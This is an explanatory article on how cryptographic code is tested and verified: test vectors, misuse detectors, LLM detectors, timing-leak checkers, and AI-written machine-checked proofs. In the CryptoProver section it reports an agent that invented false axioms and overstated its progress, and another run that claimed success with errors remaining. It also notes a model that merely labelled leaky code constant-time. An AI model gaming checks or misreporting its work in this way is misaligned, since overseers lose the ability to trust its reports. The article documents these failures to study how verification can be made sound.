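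The other bug made the library reject valid ECDSA signatures. ECDSA signs a hash of the message, a fixed-length fingerprint, and sometimes has to shorten the hash first. In one case the library should have cut a 256-bit hash to 192 bits by removing the last 64. But it first converted the hash to a number, which dropped any zeros at the start. If the hash began with 32 zero bits, the library treated it as 224 bits long and removed only 32. About one hash in 4.3 billion begins that way, so a test with a million random messages would have only a 0.02% chance of finding the bug. Wycheproof includes a message chosen because its hash has those zeros.

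These vectors turn known attacks into functional tests, which is possible because the standards specify exactly what the code must accept and reject. Google cautioned that a library may pass and still be insecure, since the tests cover only the attacks the team included.

Test vectors also can't show how an application manages its keys and nonces. An AES-GCM vector supplies the key and the nonce, and the test checks only what the algorithm does with them. Even if the library that Gemini's Rust program called passed every vector for ChaCha20-Poly1305, the program would still repeat its nonce.

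### Test vectors as the oracle for generated code

In *Automated Creation of Source Code Variants of a Cryptographic Hash Function Implementation*, Pelofske, Urias and Liebrock (2024) used test vectors to judge code from language models. They asked three open models from 2023 to rewrite each of the four functions in a C program for SHA-1, an older hash function, without changing what the function did. They put each rewritten function back into the program, compiled it with 13 compiler settings and checked the output on four test vectors.

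The models produced 154,433 rewrites, of which 55,162 compiled under every setting. Of these, 48,634 (88%) also passed all four vectors every time. But the vectors could not distinguish new implementations from copies, and 35,022 of the passing functions were identical to the original apart from comments and spacing.

Another 858 rewrites gave the right hash for at least one test vector and the wrong hash for at least one other under every compiler setting. A further 210 did so only under some settings. SHA-1 processes a message in blocks of 64 bytes, so a function that mishandles the second block, for example, can still be right for every short message. Some of these functions would have passed a test that used only one vector. Another 2,754 were wrong on all four vectors but still produced 40-character outputs that changed with the input, so a developer glancing at the results might have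 taken them for working hash functions.

Using tools that detect memory errors, Pelofske and colleagues also found 16 functions that were unsafe because they accessed memory outside an array, yet had passed all four test vectors under at least one compiler setting. The test program read the hash from its expected place in memory and did not check for anything written elsewhere.

The study is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes, because the models it tested were old and were given the original code. Even a perfect implementation of SHA-1 is unsuitable for detecting tampering, because researchers have found two different inputs with the same hash.

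### How misuse detectors encode rules

*Beyond Static Tools* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2024) cites an analysis of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities, of which 83% came from applications misusing a library and 17% were flaws in an algorithm's implementation. Test vectors are aimed at implementation flaws, and misuse detectors at the more common library misuse.

*CryptoGuard* (2018) describes a detector for Java with 16 rules about insecure practices. Several of them concern constants where a program should use a secret or random value. Consider this code:

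```
byte[] k = "ThisIsASecretKey".getBytes("UTF-8");
SecretKeySpec key = new SecretKeySpec(k, "AES");
```

CryptoGuard starts at the call that creates the key, traces the value of `k` back to its source, and raises an alert because that source is a constant. The trace also reaches `UTF-8`, a constant that only names a text encoding. CryptoGuard has extra steps to discard harmless constants like this one, which would otherwise cause many false alarms.

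CogniCrypt, another Java detector, checks code against rules for correct use. *CrySL* (2017) introduced the language for writing these rules. For each part of a library, a cryptography expert specifies which functions a program should call, in what order and with which values. CogniCrypt turns the rules into a static analysis and reports code that breaks them. For example, a rule for Java's hashing class, shown in *Dealing with Variability in API Misuse Specification* (2021), names the algorithm, the data and the resulting hash, then lists the relevant function calls. This approach can catch mistakes that nobody thought to list, but it may flag a secure program that uses the library in a way the expert didn't foresee.

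The experts have to write these rules by hand. In other areas, a tool can infer correct use from what most programs do, but *CrySL* points out that most uses of cryptographic libraries are insecure. CryptoGuard found at least one misuse in 39 of 46 projects from the Apache Software Foundation, a major publisher of open-source software.

Rules can also fail on trivial variations. Java accepts the name of the outdated cipher DES in upper or lower case, but Masood and Vargas Martin report that CryptoGuard missed it when a programmer wrote `des`. *From base cases to backdoors* (2025) tested six tools, including CryptoGuard, CogniCrypt and CodeQL, on 23 basic examples of unusual but real ways to call cryptographic functions. All six tools failed to analyze the same 12 examples correctly, and those 12 patterns accounted for over a fifth of the 59,002 calls in the study's data. Some languages have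 few specialized tools, so Elsayed and colleagues had to write their own analyzer for Rust.

### Are language models better detectors?

CryptoAPI-Bench, a common test for these tools, is a set of short Java programs, some with a misuse and some without. In the harder ones, the insecure value passes through several functions or classes before it reaches the library. CryptoGuard's developers built the benchmark, so it could favour their tool, although their original comparison reported results only for the six rules that all the tools covered. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a review of the field, notes that the programs are too small to show how well a tool works on a large project.

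Masood and Vargas Martin compared three static analysis tools with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They used CryptoAPI-Bench and part of the OWASP Benchmark, a larger set of Java programs:

| Detector | CryptoAPI-Bench: misuses flagged (of 144) | CryptoAPI-Bench: secure programs flagged (of 37) | OWASP: misuses flagged (of 477) | OWASP: secure programs flagged (of 498) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
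| GPT-4o-mini | 141 | 37 | 477 | 498 |
| CryptoGuard | 120 | 19 | 437 | 27 |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 | 28 | 259 | 200 |
| Snyk Code | 93 | 30 | 477 | 498 |

They conclude that GPT-4o-mini surpassed the static tools on CryptoAPI-Bench, because it had the highest F-score. This score combines precision (the share of alerts that are right) with recall (the share of misuses found):

F = 2 × correct alerts / (2 × correct alerts + false alarms + missed misuses)

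On CryptoAPI-Bench, GPT-4o-mini had an F1 score of 87.6% and CryptoGuard had 84.8%. But GPT-4o-mini flagged every secure program in both benchmarks. About 80% of the programs in CryptoAPI-Bench contain a misuse, so a tool that flagged every program without reading it would score 88.6%, higher than any of the real detectors.

The researchers also tested 30 programs, 29 of which contained disguised misuses, such as one that starts with the name `AES` and replaces the A with a D. GPT-4o-mini flagged all 30, including the secure one, and scored 98.3%. The researchers take this score as evidence of its robustness, but a tool that flags every program would get the same score. The model's explanations show that it recognized at least some of the disguises, but the scores don't show that it could tell secure code from insecure code.

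Masood and Vargas Martin attribute the false alarms to the model's tendency to recommend good practice even when nothing is wrong. They argue that recall matters most for security, since a missed flaw can do more harm than a false alarm. That is reasonable up to a point, but developers start to ignore a detector that is often wrong. *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026) cites a study of six Java tools in which developers often rejected alerts because so many were false. On the OWASP programs, CryptoGuard seems clearly more useful, since it found 92% of the misuses and wrongly flagged only 5% of the secure programs.

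Newer models may be better at recognizing secure code, but according to the paper on Go, earlier comparisons showed that language models detect more kinds of misuse and raise more false alarms. A model can also look for flaws that no rule about library calls would cover. *CryptoScope* (2025) describes a system that gives a language model relevant cryptographic knowledge and asks it to find logic errors in cryptographic code. The system found nine previously unknown flaws in 20 open-source projects. This shows that such a system can be useful, but not how many flaws it missed.

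### Measuring running time

A program can use a sound algorithm correctly and still leak its key through timing. *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024) lists the main causes. A program may use a secret to choose which code to run, how many times to repeat a loop, or which entry in a table to read. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, so an attacker on the same machine may be able to work out which entry the program read. On some processors, instructions such as division also take longer for some numbers than for others.

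Constant-time code avoids these dependencies. Its running time can still depend on public facts, such as the length of a message.

One way to check for leaks is to measure them. The tool dudect runs a function many times on two groups of inputs, typically one fixed input and a series of random ones, and records how long each run takes. It then uses Welch's t-test, a standard way to tell whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain:

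t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

Here m is the average time in each group, v is the variance (a measure of how much the times vary) and n is the number of runs. Suppose the averages are 1,000 and 1,002 processor cycles, and the variance in each group is 2,500. With 10,000 runs per group, t is about 2.8 in size, which is only moderate evidence of a leak. With a million runs per group, it is about 28, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

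This method tests the real program on a real processor, so it can catch causes of delay that nobody anticipated. But a small value of t may only mean that the tester needed more runs or different inputs. A result from one processor may also not hold on another.

### Analyzing the code or the binary

Other tools examine what the program does instead of timing it. They usually assume that an attacker can see which branches the program takes and which memory addresses it accesses, but not the data itself. Code is constant-time in this sense if any two runs that differ only in their secrets look the same to the attacker. Like noninterference, this property is defined by comparing runs.

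ct-verif combines two copies of a program, much as in Clarkson and Schneider's description of self-composition, and tries to prove that they always take the same path and use the same memory addresses even when their secrets differ. It analyzes an intermediate form of the code that the compiler produces, while Binsec/Rel analyzes the final machine code. Binsec/Rel treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for two secrets that would make the runs differ, usually up to a limit on run length. Unlike dudect, these tools can cover many inputs at once, but they can miss leaks that their assumed attacker wouldn't see, such as a division that takes longer for some secrets than for others.

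It matters which version of the code a tool examines, because a compiler can undo the programmer's precautions. Suppose a program must choose between `a` and `b` according to a secret bit. An `if` statement could reveal the bit, so the programmer uses arithmetic instead:

```
result = bit * a + (1 - bit) * b;
```

A compiler may recognize that this code only selects one of two values and replace it with a conditional jump, which takes a different path depending on the bit. Compilers are allowed to make this change because the result is the same, but the program may now leak the bit. *Breaking Bad* (2024) found secret-dependent operations of this kind in compiled versions of well-regarded cryptographic libraries whose developers had written the source code to avoid them.

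Checking the binary is therefore safer, but it can also miss leaks. Some checkers first use a decompiler, which translates machine code back into a higher-level form. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) show in *Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis* that this translation can remove a leak, so the checker approves a binary that is not constant-time. They modified one decompiler to preserve the leaks.

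### ZeroLeak: a language model and a leakage checker

In *ZeroLeak*, Tol and Sunar (2023) had GPT-4 write the AES cipher in C, one function at a time. They confirmed that the code produced the right ciphertext for a known input and decrypted it correctly. They then checked for timing leaks with Microwalk, a tool that runs a binary on many random inputs and records its execution path and memory accesses. Microwalk calculates the mutual information between these records and the inputs, which is zero if the records reveal nothing about the inputs.

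GPT-4's working cipher leaked through 29 lines of code, 11 in the encryption functions and 18 in the decryption functions. All of them read tables at positions that depended on secret data. This is a common way to write AES, and a known-answer test cannot detect the leak because the table entries are correct.

ZeroLeak then prompted the model to repair the code, giving it the leaking line and the cause of the leak. It checked that each new version compiled, worked and no longer leaked, and prompted the model again if any check failed. Precise instructions mattered because a model prompted only to make code "constant-time" might interpret the term as referring to how running time grows with input size. GPT-4 fixed every leaking function except one used in decryption.

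Tol and Sunar also compared nine models on 18 leaks in small functions, allowing up to five attempts at each. GPT-4 fixed 17 and GPT-3.5 fixed 11. An editing model from the original Codex family fixed 8, and Google's chat-bison, based on PaLM 2, fixed 5. Another Google model changed nothing in a leaky function except to add a comment saying it was constant-time. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

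Microwalk also caught problems in code whose source looked safe. One function compared three pairs of characters without an `if` statement, joining the comparisons with `&&`, C's "and" operator. The compiler produced three conditional jumps. The source was not constant-time either, because C stops evaluating an `&&` expression at the first comparison that fails.

The results show that a model can use feedback from a checker to remove leaks it left in its first attempt. They are weaker evidence that the repaired code is secure, because Microwalk provided both the feedback for the repairs and the test of whether they worked. Microwalk also checks only the inputs it runs, so it could miss a leak that occurs for a few rare keys. Ruling out such leaks would take a proof covering every key.

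Checkers can also disagree. Tol and Sunar tested defences against Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors guess which path a program will take and start work on it early. They compiled 16 small vulnerable functions with a compiler's built-in defence. One tool, Pitchfork, still flagged all 16, while another, Spectector, flagged only one and did not finish analyzing a second. This is partly because the tools define security differently. Pitchfork flags code if the processor's early work can reveal any secret, whereas Spectector flags it only if that work can reveal more than the program would in normal execution.

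In a survey cited by Tol and Sunar, 61.4% of people who write cryptographic libraries either didn't know about tools for checking constant-time code or didn't use them.

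## What do machine-checked proofs establish about cryptographic code, and what do they assume?

A proof can cover every key and every message, which no set of tests can do. In formal verification, a person or a language model states a property of a program in logic and writes a proof that the program has it. A proof checker then checks each step. If the checker accepts the proof, the property holds for every input the statement covers. By contrast, the bounded model checking of generated C described earlier covered only program runs up to a fixed length.

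People use the phrase "formally verified" for very different things, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles is optimistic about machine-checked proofs but notes that verified systems can still have bugs. For cryptographic code, the phrase can mean that the code computes the right function, that it runs without memory errors or timing leaks, or that the encryption scheme itself resists attack. A proof of one of these usually doesn't establish the others.

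### Code that computes the right function

Let P be the program and F its specification, such as a mathematical description of the ChaCha20 cipher. The program is functionally correct if

P(x) = F(x) for every allowed input x

"Allowed" might mean that the key is exactly 32 bytes long. A known-answer test makes the same comparison, but for one x at a time.

HACL* is a cryptographic library with machine-checked proofs. Its developers write each algorithm in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them, and then translate the code into C. Firefox and Python include code from it.

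Fiat-Crypto generates code for the arithmetic in elliptic-curve cryptography, and Chrome uses some of that code. The arithmetic involves numbers too large for a processor to handle in one step, so a program has to split each number into pieces and carry digits between them. A mistake in one carry may affect only a tiny fraction of inputs. Fiat-Crypto's developers used Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq, to prove that the generated code gives the right result for every input.

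### Code that runs safely

A program can return the right answer and still write outside an array or reveal a key through its running time. Besides correctness, HACL*'s developers prove that their F* code is memory-safe and constant-time, meaning that no branch or memory address depends on a secret. But an ordinary C compiler can introduce such a branch. The developers of Jasmin, a language close to assembly, proved that its compiler preserves both what a program computes and the constant-time property. In 2019 José Bacelar Almeida and colleagues used Jasmin to write fast assembly code for ChaCha20-Poly1305, with proofs that it was correct and constant-time.

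### Schemes that resist a defined attacker

Proofs about an encryption scheme usually define security as a game. The attacker submits pairs of messages of equal length. A hidden coin toss decides whether the attacker receives encryptions of the first message in every pair or of the second, and the attacker tries to guess which. A secure scheme keeps the chance of guessing correctly very close to one half.

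An attacker can always win this game against ECB mode by submitting one message with two identical blocks and one with two different blocks, then checking the ciphertext for a repeated block. The attack works even if a programmer has proved that the ECB code is functionally correct, memory-safe and constant-time.

For counter mode with random 96-bit nonces, the argument changes the game in small steps. It first replaces AES with a truly random function. If no attacker with realistic computing power can distinguish the two with an advantage above ε, this changes the attacker's chance by at most ε. As long as no nonce repeats, the keystream is now random and reveals nothing about the coin toss. After q messages, the chance of a repeat is at most q(q − 1)/2⁹⁷, so

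chance of a correct guess ≤ 1/2 + ε + q(q − 1)/2⁹⁷

With about 4.3 billion messages (2³²), the last term is roughly one in 8.6 billion. The claim that ε is small is a hardness assumption. Nobody has proved it, but cryptographers believe it because decades of attempts to break AES have failed.

EasyCrypt and CryptoVerif check arguments like this. In EasyCrypt, a person writes the sequence of games and most of the reasoning, while CryptoVerif searches for much of the sequence automatically. Both can help connect a scheme to real code, but a proof about the scheme alone does not show that any particular program implements it correctly.

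### From a published standard to checked Rust code

Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a complete example from SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure. Microsoft has released proofs for its Rust versions of SHA-3, a hash function, and ML-KEM, a post-quantum method for agreeing on a secret key. Preview builds of Windows already use this code.

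Microsoft first translates the NIST standard into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and keeps the same loops and steps so reviewers can compare the two line by line. The Lean version also runs, so the team can test it on official test vectors.

One part of ML-KEM is the number-theoretic transform, which makes it faster to multiply polynomials. It updates pairs among 256 numbers, keeping only remainders after division by 3329. If a pair is (a, b) and the multiplier is z, the new pair is

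(a + zb, a − zb)

For a = 5, b = 2 and z = 17, this gives 39 and −29, and −29 becomes 3300 after adding 3329. The Rust code stores these values as unsigned 16-bit integers, which cannot be negative. A careless subtraction could wrap around to 65,507, whose remainder modulo 3329 is 2256 rather than 3300. The optimized code therefore has to take steps the standard doesn't mention, and each could introduce an error.

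Microsoft's engineers write ordinary Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates it into a Lean function that takes an array and returns an updated one. The team then proves a theorem that, leaving out some details, looks like this:

poly(ntt(a)) = NTT(poly(a)) for every well-formed array a

Here `ntt` is the translated Rust function, NTT is the specification, and poly maps an array to the polynomial it represents. AI agents write many of the proofs and help draft the specifications. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects each one regardless of who wrote it.

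The theorem depends on several things that Lean does not prove. The Lean specification has to match the standard, and Aeneas has to translate the Rust code faithfully. Microsoft also relies on small, manually reviewed descriptions of some special processor instructions. Aeneas works from an intermediate form of the program, so the theorem doesn't cover mistakes the compiler makes after that stage.

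This is a strong result about functional correctness, and Rust's rules also exclude many memory errors. But the theorem covers only the values the function returns, not its timing, and it gives no evidence for the hardness assumption behind ML-KEM.

### When a language model writes the proof

In principle, an unreliable model can write the proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones. But if the model can also change the statement or the assumptions, it can pass the checker more easily by changing them than by proving the original statement.

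Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, ran into this problem with an early version of their system, CryptoProver. They gave it curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal uses, with 1,178 proofs missing. They checked its work with Verus, which verifies whether Rust code meets conditions that a programmer attaches to each function.

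The agent reported completing 97.1% of the work. A manual audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms it had invented, meaning statements that Verus accepts without proof. All but one of these axioms were false for some inputs. Five other proofs worked on their own but broke proofs elsewhere in the library. The agent's instructions prohibited both kinds of mistake, but no program enforced those two rules. An automatic check enforced a third rule, against changing the specification, and the agent never bypassed that check.

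The researchers then added automatic checks that reject new axioms and changes that damage other files. They also started fresh sessions more often, because all the inventions they traced had happened in long ones. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for a total of $45, so it had evidently been capable of the proofs all along.

In the main run, CryptoProver used Claude Fable 5 and finished the curve25519-dalek proof in 11.4 hours for $467. Verus reported 2,031 successful checks and no errors. The older Claude Opus 4.8 also succeeded, but took 62.3 hours. Without CryptoProver's tools and checks, Fable 5 stopped after 7.4 hours and $1,117 and reported success although seven errors remained.

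The library's developers had needed three people and five months to produce their own proof. Sun, Fong and colleagues acknowledge that the times are not directly comparable. People had already given CryptoProver the conditions for the library's public functions, a trusted collection of definitions and mathematical facts, and the order in which to work. The team also chose libraries that suited the method, so these successes do not show how often it would succeed on cryptographic libraries in general.

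CryptoProver then verified a ChaCha20 library from RustCrypto, a group of open-source developers, in 15 minutes for $4.14. This proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors. For both libraries, the proofs establish only functional correctness. They don't cover timing, or whether people wrote the right conditions.

These projects verified code that people had written. When an agent writes the code, *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) recommends treating the agent as unreliable and checking its work in several ways. The code is written in Ada/SPARK, a language designed for verification, and a tool tries to prove that it meets its specification. The code must then pass known-answer tests and exchange messages correctly with independent software such as OpenSSH. The method also uses timing tools, including dudect, which can find leaks that the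 proofs don't cover but cannot prove that none remain.

### Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzz tests, each of which feeds automatically generated inputs to part of a library and looks for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the team turned the expected results of 239 existing tests from this project into formal statements. Each statement requires the compiled program to exit normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmer wrote into the test).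 Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks.

According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Some proofs therefore cover a corrected version of the code, not the original. Claude failed to prove some targets, and Anthropic is publishing specifications for those.

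Most of these proofs are about safe execution rather than cryptography. They cover every input up to the limit, which removes the sampling problem, but they don't check any property the original test left out, such as whether a ciphertext reveals repeated blocks.

Some of the project's other proofs concern functional correctness. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of Python's behaviour. The team then compared it with the standard Python interpreter on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 differences involved known edge cases. The comparison shows why a verified program still needs testing, since the proof couldn't establish that the formal description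 matched the Python people actually use.

The proofs also apply to a particular computing environment, in which single-threaded programs run on RISC-V processors with all the library code built into one file. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, cites Anthropic as acknowledging that most people instead run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to other code when the program starts. Compiling the same source for a different processor produces different instructions, so the proofs don't automatically carry over.

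Leip's project, from the security companies Zellic and V12, began in mid-September 2026 and published an x86 proof by the end of October. The proof covers a program's execution from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. But the theorem assumes a specific processor and no outside interference, and it doesn't rule out a crash before the program's main function begins.

### Connecting Signal's security to its machine code

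In November 2026, Google DeepMind went further by proving that some compiled code resists attackers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that verified parts of libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption. A person guides one agent in writing the specification. Other agents write proofs, which count only if Lean's kernel verifies them against the approved specification.

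The proofs cover how two people establish a shared secret and how Signal keeps changing their keys as they talk. The properties they cover include forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become private again after an attacker loses access. Signal's users care about these properties, but a functional test that sends a message and reads it back does not check for either one.

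The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how ARM processors execute instructions. A reviewer needs to read only the trusted lines, but 26,000 lines of formal logic is still a lot, and a mistake in any of them could matter.

EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents analyzed a small program that uses libsignal for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the proofs exclude group chats, the phone apps, key generation, and side channels such as timing.

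The last omission matters because a predictable key would defeat the encryption even though every proved theorem would still be true. In 2008 the developers of Debian, a version of Linux, disclosed that their own change to the OpenSSL library had made the keys it generated guessable. A proof that the cipher computed the right output would not have caught the error, which was in the code that supplied random numbers.

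### When the specification is too weak

A specification can be true of a program and still fail to say what its author meant. Someone might specify encryption E and decryption D with key k like this:

D(k, E(k, m)) = m for every key k and message m

A program that returns every message unchanged, without encrypting anything, satisfies this. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that choosing specifications and assumptions has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easier to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this part remaining difficult. But CryptoProver's results support their argument, because its agent could produce the proofs once people had supplied the right statements and stopped it from changing the assumptions.

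Writing a specification is easier for a standard algorithm than for a new application. NIST has already defined what ML-KEM must compute, and anyone can run Microsoft's Lean version on the official test vectors. A new website has no comparable document defining who may read each file.

### Flaws outside the proof

In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, a library with verified components from the company Cryspen, gave wrong results on some ARM processors. The error was in a substitute that programmers had written for a special instruction those processors lack. Cryspen corrected it and explained that the substitute was outside the verified code. This is consistent with the proofs, but a developer who chose the library because it was "verified" would still have received wrong results on those processors. Microsoft's reviewed descriptions of processor instructions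 must similarly be trusted.

The proof software can have bugs too. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows Lean displaying check marks beside a short, nonsensical proof of a theorem that took mathematicians over 350 years to prove. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. Ilunga stresses that the kernel was sound, so the bug gives little reason to doubt the Signal or SymCrypt proofs. But it does show that a check mark is weaker evidence than a careful audit of what the kernel checked and which assumptions it used.

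A security proof can also leave out a step that matters. Researchers proved in 2005 that the handshake in WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi at the time, kept its key secret. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could resend one of the handshake messages and make a device install the same key again. This reset the nonce, so the device encrypted new data with a keystream it had already used. They explained that their attack did not contradict the proof, which did not cover how many times a device installs the key.

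An application can reuse a nonce even if the cipher it calls is fully verified. CryptoProver's proof for RustCrypto's ChaCha20 code, for example, would not stop a program like Gemini's from doing so. Ruling that out requires a theorem about the program that calls the cipher, with a specification that forbids repeated nonces.
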